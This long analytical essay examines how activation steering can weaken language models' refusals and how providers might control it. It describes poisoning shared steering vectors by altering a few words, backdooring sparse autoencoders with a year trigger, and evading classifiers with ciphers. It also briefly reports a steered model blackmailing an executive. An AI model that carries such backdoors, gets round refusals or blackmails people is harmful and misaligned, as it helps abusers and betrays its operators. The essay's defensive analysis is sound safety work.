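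An attacker who can add vectors but can't read the activations can therefore still carry out a partial attack, so hiding the activations from customers does not make a steering interface safe. The method needs a service that accepts any vector. Anthropic's and Goodfire's services instead let customers choose from a menu of features, which gives an attacker fewer directions to try. The brand identity case shows that such a menu can still contain harmful directions. The attacker also has to send the same harmful request up to several hundred times, which a provider that keeps logs could notice. Anyone who holds the weights has no reason to use this method, because computing the refusal direction is quicker and works better.

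### Tampering with shared steering data

If an ordinary vector can weaken refusal by accident, a supplier can deliberately make one that weakens it and still looks ordinary. Aidakhmetov and colleagues tested whether users would notice. People already share steering vectors for several popular open-weight models on Hugging Face, though on a much smaller scale than models.

The supplier publishes the vector with pairs of texts, one with a request for the advertised behaviour and one without. The supplier tampers with a few words in these texts before computing the vector from them, so a user who recomputes the difference between the two groups of texts gets exactly the published vector.

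Aidakhmetov and colleagues made vectors for both Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, with four purposes for each model: answering in Spanish, in French, in lower case or with bold text. Each vector came from 40 texts. The researchers altered 4 to 6 per cent of the tokens, about three per text, mostly by swapping a word for a near-synonym, such as "message" for "letter".

Such small changes can matter because they all shift the difference between the two groups slightly away from refusal, so averaging does not cancel them. Before the attack, the vectors were nearly perpendicular to the refusal direction, with cosine similarities between −0.10 and 0.10. Afterwards, they pointed partly against it, with similarities between −0.22 and −0.59.

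The altered vectors had attack success rates of 20 to 55 per cent on plain harmful requests. With the unaltered vectors, the rate was below 11 per cent in seven of the eight combinations. The rate was highest with the lower-case vector for Llama 3.1 8B, where altering the vector raised it from 4 to 55 per cent.

The altered vectors still had their advertised effects. In six combinations, the altered vector produced the promised language or format at a rate within 7 percentage points of the original's, and in the other two it did so more often. A user who tried the altered vectors on harmless prompts would have been satisfied with all of them except the lower-case vector for Gemma, which worked badly even before the attack.

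Reading the texts did not help much either. Aidakhmetov and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to look for harmful entries or signs of tampering, and it flagged 17 of 960 altered texts. Eleven of those were versions of one request to explain a refrigerator to a ten-year-old, in which a swapped noun happened to produce something alarming. A supplier could run the same check first and replace any texts it flagged.

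The supplier may never use the vector themselves. If a company adds it to a customer-service chatbot to make the chatbot answer in Spanish, anyone who talks to the chatbot can take advantage of its weaker refusals without a jailbreak prompt or access to the activations.

### Cleaning a suspect vector

A more effective defence was to remove the suspect vector's component along the refusal direction, as in the toy example. This applies directional ablation to the steering vector instead of the model's activations, so the model keeps its own refusal component. The user needs read access to find the direction.

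On average, cleaning closed about 82 per cent of the gap in attack success between the altered and the original vectors. For a vector that had raised the rate from 4 to 55 per cent, that would lower it to about 13 per cent. The advertised behaviour changed by at most 9 percentage points in any combination.

The same repair had reduced the effects that Li and colleagues measured by only 15 to 25 per cent. It probably worked better in the poisoning experiment because the attacker targeted one measured refusal direction and the defender removed that same direction. The trait vectors were not aimed at that direction, and they seem to have disturbed refusal in several ways. The repair would do almost nothing for random vectors and most harmful features, because they have hardly any component along the refusal direction to remove.

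An attacker might therefore get past this defence by targeting another direction that controls refusal. Aidakhmetov and colleagues did not test this, and neither of their models has more than 8 billion parameters. Their results support cleaning vectors from strangers, but a cleaned vector still needs testing on harmful requests. Screening the vectors that customers submit is the next step for a provider, and it has the same limits.

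### Tampering with the autoencoder

A supplier can also hide the change in the second half of a sparse autoencoder. Ahlers and colleagues tested this attack by trying to make models add a line that prints "Hello World" to every program they wrote, a behaviour that is harmless and easy to recognise. They did not change the models' own weights.

The attack was tried at every layer of Gemma 3 4B, Qwen3 1.7B and Llama 3.1 8B, one layer at a time. The median success rates were 92.4, 87.8 and 88.1 per cent, and no model added the line with the original autoencoder. In a second version, the model was supposed to add the line only if the prompt gave the year as 2024, and leave it out for 2023. At Gemma's best layer, it did both correctly for 98.6 per cent of tasks, but at one of the worst layers the figure was only 7.9 per cent.

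Standard quality tests would often have missed the tampering. Errors in rebuilding the activation grew by less than 5 per cent at all nine layers Ahlers and colleagues checked. But at one of Qwen's layers, another measure, of how well the model still predicted text, got clearly worse.

A drop in the model's performance would not have been a reliable sign of tampering, since even an untampered autoencoder can lower performance a lot. Llama 3.1 8B solved 67.6 per cent of the programming tasks on its own and a median of 20.1 per cent with the original autoencoder inserted. It solved more with the tampered one, a median of 33.8 per cent.

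Ahlers and colleagues did not try to weaken refusal, so their results don't show how often such an attack would succeed. The training method could in principle teach the autoencoder any behaviour that the attacker can supply examples of, and refusal is easier to disturb than most. Cleaning a tampered autoencoder would also be harder than cleaning a steering vector. A steering vector is the same for every token, so a user can check it once, whereas a tampered autoencoder's changes depend on which features are active and may appear only when a prompt contains a particular year.

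## Controls on weights and on activation interfaces

A developer cannot take back a model's weights after publishing them, whereas a company can remove a tampered autoencoder it has installed. Nearly every other control depends on whether the developer has published the weights.

### Releasing the weights

A downloaded copy of a model runs without contacting the developer. If the developer later learns that the model gives dangerous help once someone has ablated its refusals, the developer can delete its own download page, publish a safer version or change the licence, but the copies on other people's machines stay as they were, and their owners can pass them on.

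Once the weights are released, the developer can't enforce controls on activations either. Such a control is a rule in the program that runs the model, for example a line that rejects any steering vector above a certain length. Anyone who has the weights can run them with a program that lacks this line. The developer can still recommend a program with safeguards, and a business that downloads the model may want them as protection from its own customers. But the only protections present in every copy are those in the weights themselves. These include any resistance to tampering that the developer has trained into the model, which is weak so far, and any gaps where the developer left out dangerous knowledge.

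Keeping the weights closed therefore stops more people than any other control, but most of them mean no harm. In July 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, posted a letter in favour of open-weight models. Twenty-five large companies had signed it, including the security company CrowdStrike, according to *Nvidia, Microsoft and IBM among companies endorsing open-weight AI models* (Combs, 2026). The letter, which Microsoft (2026) has put online, compares open models to the open-source software on which American companies and federal agencies built their systems. The signatories argue that open models widen access, encourage competition and give people more control over the technology they rely on. Some of them have a commercial interest in open models, as does Nvidia, which sells the chips needed to run downloaded models, but the argument doesn't depend on who makes it. Nearly all the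 experiments on removing refusal, and on defending against its removal, also used open weights.

How much a release adds to the danger depends on what people can already download. Before release, a developer can estimate the added danger by ablating and fine-tuning a copy of its model, measuring what the copy can do, and comparing it with the best open model after the same treatment. If the attacked copy solves 81 per cent of a set of hacking tasks and the best open model solves 75 per cent, the release adds 6 points. If the best open model solves 33 per cent, it adds 48. Comparing the attacked copy with the developer's own unattacked model would not measure the added danger, because a criminal will not choose the version that refuses.

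### Protecting weights that stay closed

Someone who steals a model's weights gains the same access that everyone gets when a developer releases them. In a 2024 report for the research organisation RAND, Nevo, Karpur and colleagues set out how developers could protect their weights. According to RAND, a thief would have a "nearly unrestrained ability to abuse them".

The report defines five security levels. Level 1 should stop amateurs, and level 2 should stop professional hackers who make only a limited effort. Level 3 should stop criminal groups and insiders, level 4 the ordinary operations of the most capable states, and level 5 the operations those states care about most. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, the security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report, counts 38 distinct ways to get at the weights. The report estimates which kinds of attacker could use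 each one.

Some protections are simple in principle, such as keeping fewer copies of the weights, giving fewer people access to them, and limiting how much data can leave the machines that hold them. At two bytes per weight, a model with 70 billion parameters takes up 140 gigabytes. If no more than 1 gigabyte a day can leave, a thief needs at least 140 days to steal the model, which gives the developer time to notice.

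The same limit would not stop a steering vector from leaking, because a vector of 5,120 numbers takes up about 10 kilobytes and would get out in about a second. The vector is harmless on its own, but an insider with read access could easily pass it to an insider with write access. The method of finding the vector is even harder to contain, and is already public. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) extends the framework to such knowledge, with 44 attack vectors and five levels of its own, and notes that some insights can leak through a brief conversation.

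The higher security levels are expensive. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, by Nevo, proposes a national programme to reach the top one. The Institute for Security and Technology describes a task force that is working on a standard for that level. The standard covers insiders and suppliers as well as hackers, and the task force acknowledges that it is difficult to meet while staying productive. Some requirements concern buildings and hardware that a company has to plan years ahead.

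An employee who controls the serving program could add a few lines that ablate a direction in the model's activations, for one customer or for all of them. Protecting the weights from theft would not prevent this, but the developer can require a second person to approve every change to the program. It can also send harmful test requests to its live service every day, as an ordinary customer would, and raise an alarm if the model stops refusing them. These tests would catch an edit that affects everyone, but probably not one that affects a single account.

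### Models on other companies' machines

A developer that lets a cloud company host its closed model also has to worry about that company's staff. A contract can forbid them to copy the weights or alter the serving program, and give the developer a right to inspect the machines. This deters the company, which has a business to lose, but is less effective against a dishonest administrator, who may have left before anyone finds the breach.

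Confidential computing helps enforce such a contract. The processor keeps the model's memory encrypted, so an administrator who copies it gets unreadable data. When the serving program starts, the hardware computes a fingerprint of the program and signs it. The developer sends the key that decrypts the weights only if the signed fingerprint matches one on a list of approved programs. If an administrator has added code to ablate a refusal direction, the fingerprint no longer matches and the developer does not send the key.

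The check identifies the running program but does not establish that the program is safe. If the approved version already contains a steering function for engineers, an administrator who can reach that function can steer the model, and the fingerprint will still match. The check also does not protect against an employee of the developer who can add programs to the approved list. Confidential computing makes faults harder to diagnose, may slow the model down, and depends on the hardware having no flaws of its own. It cannot protect an open-weight model, because there is no key to withhold.

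### A formal-tone vector meets the controls

Suppose a bank uses a closed model in its customer chatbot and has computed a steering vector to make the replies more formal. It submits the vector to the provider. The bank is honest, but one of its customers wants help with a phishing email.

In a toy version of the model, each activation has three numbers. The model refuses whenever the sum of the first two is above 4.5. The provider has found only the first of these two and treats it as the refusal direction. The third number measures formality. The phishing request produces (4, 3, 1), and the bank's vector is (−0.5, −1.5, 3).

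| What the provider adds | Activation for the phishing request | Sum of the first two numbers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (4, 3, 1) | 7 | Refuses |
| The vector once | (3.5, 1.5, 4) | 5 | Refuses |
| The vector twice | (3, 0, 7) | 3 | Answers |
| Twice, without its first number | (4, 0, 7) | 4 | Answers |
| Twice, without its first two numbers | (4, 3, 7) | 7 | Refuses |

The safest provider offers customers no steering. The bank would then ask for a formal tone in the system prompt, which would probably work nearly as well. Researchers who want to study what a model represents would lose more, because no prompt can do that. The provider may still use steering internally, so this control does not restrict insiders.

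Read-only access would let the bank see the activations and compute its vector but not apply it. This suits customers who want to monitor a model, but it carries some risk. A customer who can read the activations can find the refusal direction and measure how far each new wording of a harmful request moves the activations along it. Adversarial suffixes seem to work partly by reducing the activations' component along this direction, so a customer could use these measurements to write better suffixes. A provider can avoid much of this risk by supplying warnings or labels instead of the activations.

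With a fixed list, the provider rejects the bank's vector and offers its own tested entry for formality. This stops customers from bringing in a vector aimed at refusal, but it doesn't stop every harmful vector, as Goodfire's brand identity feature showed. Entries that are safe alone can also be unsafe together. Suppose the list has a formality entry that lowers the sum in the table by 2 and a brevity entry that lowers it by 1. Used separately, they leave the phishing request at 5 and 6, and the model refuses, but together they leave it at 4, and the model answers. A list of 100 entries has 4,950 pairs, even if each entry is used at only one strength.

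A limit on strength would let a customer add the bank's vector once but not twice. The model would then refuse the phishing request, but the bank would get a formality of 4 instead of the 7 it wanted. The limit has to apply to the length of the total vector the program adds, because a customer could otherwise double every number in the vector and add it once. Even then, the limit only protects against vectors that weaken refusal as a side effect. The bank's vector has a length of about 3.4. A vector of the same length that changes only the first number, (−3.4, 0, 0), moves the request to (0.6, 3, 1), a sum of 3.6, and the model answers.

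The provider could also screen the vector by comparing it with the refusal direction it knows. The cosine similarity is about −0.15, so the vector might well pass. If the provider removes the overlap as a precaution, the vector becomes (0, −1.5, 3), and adding it twice still leads the model to answer, because the part of the vector that causes this is still there.

### Finding the component that does the damage

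This last failure occurs in real models too. Removing the refusal direction repairs vectors poisoned along that direction, but often does little for others. *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?* (Li and Kasneci, 2026) partly repaired a sycophancy vector with an average of other vectors' harmful components, but mainly tested a repair made separately for each vector.

The formula is the familiar one for removing a component, applied to the steering vector v:

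v′ = v − b(b·v)

A program then stretches v′ to the length of the original vector. The unit vector b starts out random, and gradient descent adjusts it towards three goals. On harmful requests, the model steered with v′ should be at least as likely to produce typical words of refusal as the unsteered model. On prompts that bring out the intended behaviour, its output should be close to what it would have written with v. On harmless requests that look dangerous, it should refuse no more often than the unsteered model. The program treats the last two goals as limits. Whenever the vector breaks one, the penalty grows until the search returns to within the limit.

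Li and Kasneci made vectors for three behaviours: accepting correction, seeking power and self-awareness. They tested each vector on harmful requests, both plain and with six kinds of jailbreak. The table gives the average attack success rate in per cent, with the worst combination of behaviour and attack in brackets.

| Model | No steering | Original vector | Refusal direction removed | Learned component removed |
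|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 24.5 (43.5) | 35.0 (63.5) | 33.6 (61.4) | 15.7 (29.5) |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 9.0 (20.6) | 26.8 (59.5) | 18.8 (35.9) | 7.5 (20.3) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.5 (4.7) | 12.5 (51.2) | 10.8 (51.4) | 2.3 (8.3) |

Removing the known refusal direction left the worst case almost unchanged in two of the three models. Removing the learned component brought all three close to or below their unsteered rates. The two Qwen models became safer than they were without steering, because the search also rewards refusals beyond the original level.

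The repair also worked against three automated attacks that Li and Kasneci had left out of the search. With one of these attacks, at the strongest setting, the original vectors raised the success rate against Qwen2.5 14B by 47.7 points, while the cleaned vectors raised it by 1.4. For every model, strength and attack, the average success rate with the cleaned vectors was at most 5 points above the unsteered rate.

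The cleaned vectors also kept most of their intended effect. A judge model scored how strongly each reply showed the intended behaviour, and the cleaned vectors shifted this score 105 per cent as much as the originals did in Qwen2.5 7B, 113 per cent as much in Llama and 88 per cent as much in Qwen2.5 14B. Refusals of harmless requests that look dangerous rose by at most 3.2 points over the unsteered model.

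Li and Kasneci describe the harmful component as separable, but this is true only with the two limits in place. When they dropped both limits for one of the Llama vectors, attack success fell slightly further, but refusals of harmless requests rose by 50 points and the intended behaviour disappeared. The search has to balance reducing attack success, answering harmless requests and preserving the intended behaviour. If a provider sets the limits badly, its chatbot could refuse half of customers' awkward but harmless questions.

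Each search took about 90 minutes on one data-centre processor for the smaller models and about two hours on a newer processor for the 14-billion-parameter model. That is little computing time for the bank's single vector, but a service with 1,000 submitted vectors would need at least 1,500 processor hours, and larger models would presumably need more. The provider can't simply reuse one component for all the vectors, because the components for different behaviours had cosine similarities between 0.24 and 0.84.

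### What screening would miss

The method relies on the customer being honest. To protect the intended behaviour, the provider needs prompts that bring it out, and those will often come from the customer. The bank would supply ordinary banking questions. An attacker could submit a vector for "fewer unhelpful replies", with prompts chosen so that the intended behaviour is to answer requests the model would normally refuse. The second goal would then protect the effect that the first is supposed to remove. Li and Kasneci did not test anything like this. A provider would do better to write the prompts itself.

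Any test of reasonable size can also miss a rare failure. If a vector makes the model fulfil 1 per cent of harmful requests, a test with 100 independent requests will find no failure about 37 per cent of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰). Random vectors and harmless-looking features tend to cause rare, scattered failures of this kind.

Refusal tests don't detect other kinds of harm. The desperation vector that led Claude Sonnet 4.5 to blackmail an executive might pass a test consisting of requests for phishing emails and malware. A provider that lets customers steer an agent with access to email would also have to test how the steered agent behaves when nobody asks for anything harmful, and those tests are slower and harder to judge.

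Screening also works only for a fixed vector. If a customer submits a sparse autoencoder or code, the change to the activations depends on the prompt, so there is no single component to remove.

### Identity checks, logs and a classifier outside the model

Identity checks and logs are aimed at customers who mean harm. If the logs show someone trying one vector after another on the same harmful request, the provider can close the account. Identity checks can then make it harder for that person to return under another name. The main advantage of an interface over published weights is that the provider can withdraw access.

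In the bank's case, the bank itself would look normal in the log, but the log would record which vector was active when the phishing email went out, so the provider could withdraw that vector everywhere. Logging reduces privacy because the log contains the questions of the bank's customers, and some companies will refuse to use a service that keeps such records.

The remaining control is a classifier that reads requests and replies and blocks harmful ones. It has to run outside the steered model, because steering that suppresses refusals can also cause a classifier that reads the steered activations to fail. In the toy model, a classifier that flags a request when the first number is above 3.5 would catch the phishing request at (4, 3, 1) but miss it at (3, 0, 7). The provider can instead use a separate model, or run the classifier on an unsteered copy of the same one. The formal-tone vector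 then has no effect on the classifier's activations, so the classifier may block the phishing email even if every earlier control has failed.

Such a classifier limits the damage from a bad vector without having to recognise the vector. One of the poisoned vectors raised the attack success rate on Llama 3.1 8B from 4 to 55 per cent. If an outside classifier caught nine in ten harmful replies, whatever their cause, the rate would be 0.4 per cent without the poisoned vector and 5.5 per cent with it, which is still almost 14 times as high.

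The estimate of nine in ten may be optimistic. Llama Guard 3 missed most of the requests disguised by persuasion, although a classifier that also reads the reply has more information. A user can try to evade the classifier by asking for the answer in a cipher or splitting a harmful task into parts that look harmless. The classifier also adds computation and delay, and it will block some legitimate work, such as a security team's test of its own network.

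For the bank, a sensible provider would combine a few of these controls: a cleaned and tested formality vector of its own, a strength limit, a log and an outside classifier. An attacker would then have to defeat several mechanisms that fail for different reasons. However, a sentence in the system prompt would be enough to make the model formal, so the vector and its controls may not be worth the trouble.

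### Access for auditors and researchers

All these restrictions also hinder people who want to check a model's safety. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that auditors who can only send prompts and read replies will miss too much. With white-box access, an auditor can use gradients to search for failures, change activations directly, look for the cause of a failure and fine-tune the model to bring out abilities it doesn't normally show. They also want auditors to see documents such as the developer's records of training data and internal tests.

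If a model refuses every request about a dangerous subject, an auditor who can only prompt it cannot tell whether it lacks the information or is refusing to give it. A clever prompt might get past the refusals, but if it fails, the auditor still does not know which is true.

Developers have reasons to hesitate before giving auditors access to weights or activations. Each additional person with access to the weights makes a leak more likely. Activations can also reveal something about the weights. If a layer only multiplied its input by a 2 × 2 matrix, an auditor who saw the outputs for the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) would know the whole matrix. Real layers are far larger and not linear, so this would take a great many readings, but activations could still be useful to a competitor. Attackers may also be able to reuse an auditor's working method.

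A developer could also argue that an audit of what ordinary customers can do doesn't need white-box access, because those customers will never have it. The developer could also give auditors a version of the model that it never trained to refuse, through the usual programming interface. Auditors could then check for hidden knowledge without seeing any activations. This is a strong reply, but the auditors would have to trust that the substitute has the same abilities as the model on sale. They also couldn't use it to test whether the real model's safeguards would withstand an attack by an insider.

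Casper and colleagues propose addressing the security worry by supervising auditors' access. Auditors could submit tests through an interface that runs them on the developer's machines and returns only the results, or they could work at the developer's premises under rules about what they may take away. Contracts can add penalties for leaks. Goodfire's scheme, which let safety researchers apply to study withheld features, was a mild version of this. Anthropic's plan to embed evaluators could become a stronger version if it included access to activations.

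The main objection to white-box access is that the weights could leave the developer's premises. Supervised testing on site answers this objection, and ablation is unusually easy to supervise. The developer runs a few hundred prompts, subtracts one average activation from another and reports how the edited model behaves, so neither weights nor activations have to leave. It is still difficult to make the audit independent, because a developer that runs the tests and controls the site can also slow the work or make the results incomplete. I expect auditors to need a way to confirm that the tested model is the one customers use, and the signed fingerprints used in confidential computing might help.

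### What the rules require

The European Union's rules are more detailed. Its AI Act sets duties for companies that provide general-purpose models, and a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, gives them a way to show that they comply. The Act exempts providers of free and open-source models from some documentation duties, unless the model poses a systemic risk. It presumes such a risk when training took more than 10²⁵ operations.

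The code's chapter on safety and security covers only models with systemic risk. Companies that sign it commit to protecting a model's weights against theft and insider threats until they publish the weights or securely delete them. The commitment no longer applies if anyone can already download a more capable model. Protecting weights serves no purpose once they are public, and it serves little purpose when a better model is already public.

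For open weights, the more important part of the chapter is its requirements for safeguards. These must withstand adversarial pressure, such as fine-tuning attacks and jailbreaks, and the developer must take its release plans into account. One safeguard the chapter lists is to withhold the weights at first and widen access in stages. A developer about to publish weights could hardly call its model's refusals robust without also testing them against directional ablation, though the chapter does not include it among its examples of adversarial pressure.

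The Act does much less to constrain anyone who removes the refusals afterwards. Under the European Commission's guidelines, also from July 2025, someone who modifies a general-purpose model becomes its provider, as a rule of thumb, if the modification uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original. Ablation uses almost no computing, which makes it dangerous and also puts it far below this threshold.

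The United States relies on voluntary commitments. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the president's preferred name for AI (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). The accord creates no new regulatory requirements (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*), though Trump called it morally binding.

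Each company commits to four layers of control. It will monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, with attention to cyber, biological and chemical threats. An internal team, and then an independent outside auditor or evaluator, will check that the monitoring works. An independent committee of the board will receive the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to update their standards, and accepted that the commitments might become law.

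The accord, as quoted at length in webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), mentions neither weights nor open models. It also doesn't specify how much access the outside auditor gets, so a company could satisfy the third layer with an auditor who only sends prompts. The quoted passages don't prevent a signatory from publishing weights. Once it has, the first layer is much less effective, because the company can't monitor a copy on someone else's machine.

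In June 2026 Trump ordered a separate American framework for testing advanced models before release. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports that developers can voluntarily give the government a closed model for up to 30 days before launch. It also cites people familiar with the process as saying that open-weight models appear to be outside the framework. Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP* on 5 August that officials were considering whether to include them.

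Leaving open models out of the review may help smaller companies catch up, as some people told Fortune. But activation arithmetic makes review more important for open models than for closed ones, because developers can only address a danger in an open model before they release it. If a reviewer misses a danger in a closed model, its developer can still add a classifier, change the interface or withdraw the model the next day.

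### Selling a model without its refusals

On 31 August 2026, a start-up released the latest version of a model with its refusals removed. The Taiwanese outlet Sun Media (2026) reports that the company took an open-weight model that a Chinese laboratory had published earlier that month and removed its refusals by orthogonalisation. The company says the model has kept its ability to reason, write code and act as an agent. It offers the model for offensive cyber work, red teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses) and testing agents, and appears to be aiming at developers who find mainstream models too cautious.

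Some of these customers have a good reason to buy, since a company that tests its own defences needs help that a cautious model may refuse. Critics worry about the other customers. One investor foresaw a grey market in jailbroken models, and Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected that an American company was selling dangerous capabilities without any oversight. Sun Media notes that the voluntary review does not cover open models and that no federal policy requires developers to build particular safeguards into their models.

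The original developer can do little about this, because it has no access to the start-up's machines and an open licence usually permits changes to the model. The start-up is still much easier to control than someone with a downloaded copy at home. It has paying customers, and probably computing suppliers that could set conditions. It can keep logs, check who its customers are and run an outside classifier. It already prevents its models from producing text involving child sexual abuse or self-harm. A law could require further limits, for instance by allowing it to sell help with hacking only to customers who can show that they have permission to test the systems in question.

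Such a law would not stop people who can run the model themselves or find a host abroad, but it would affect people who can do neither. Running the largest open models takes expensive machines and some skill, and a hosting company supplies both for the price of a subscription.
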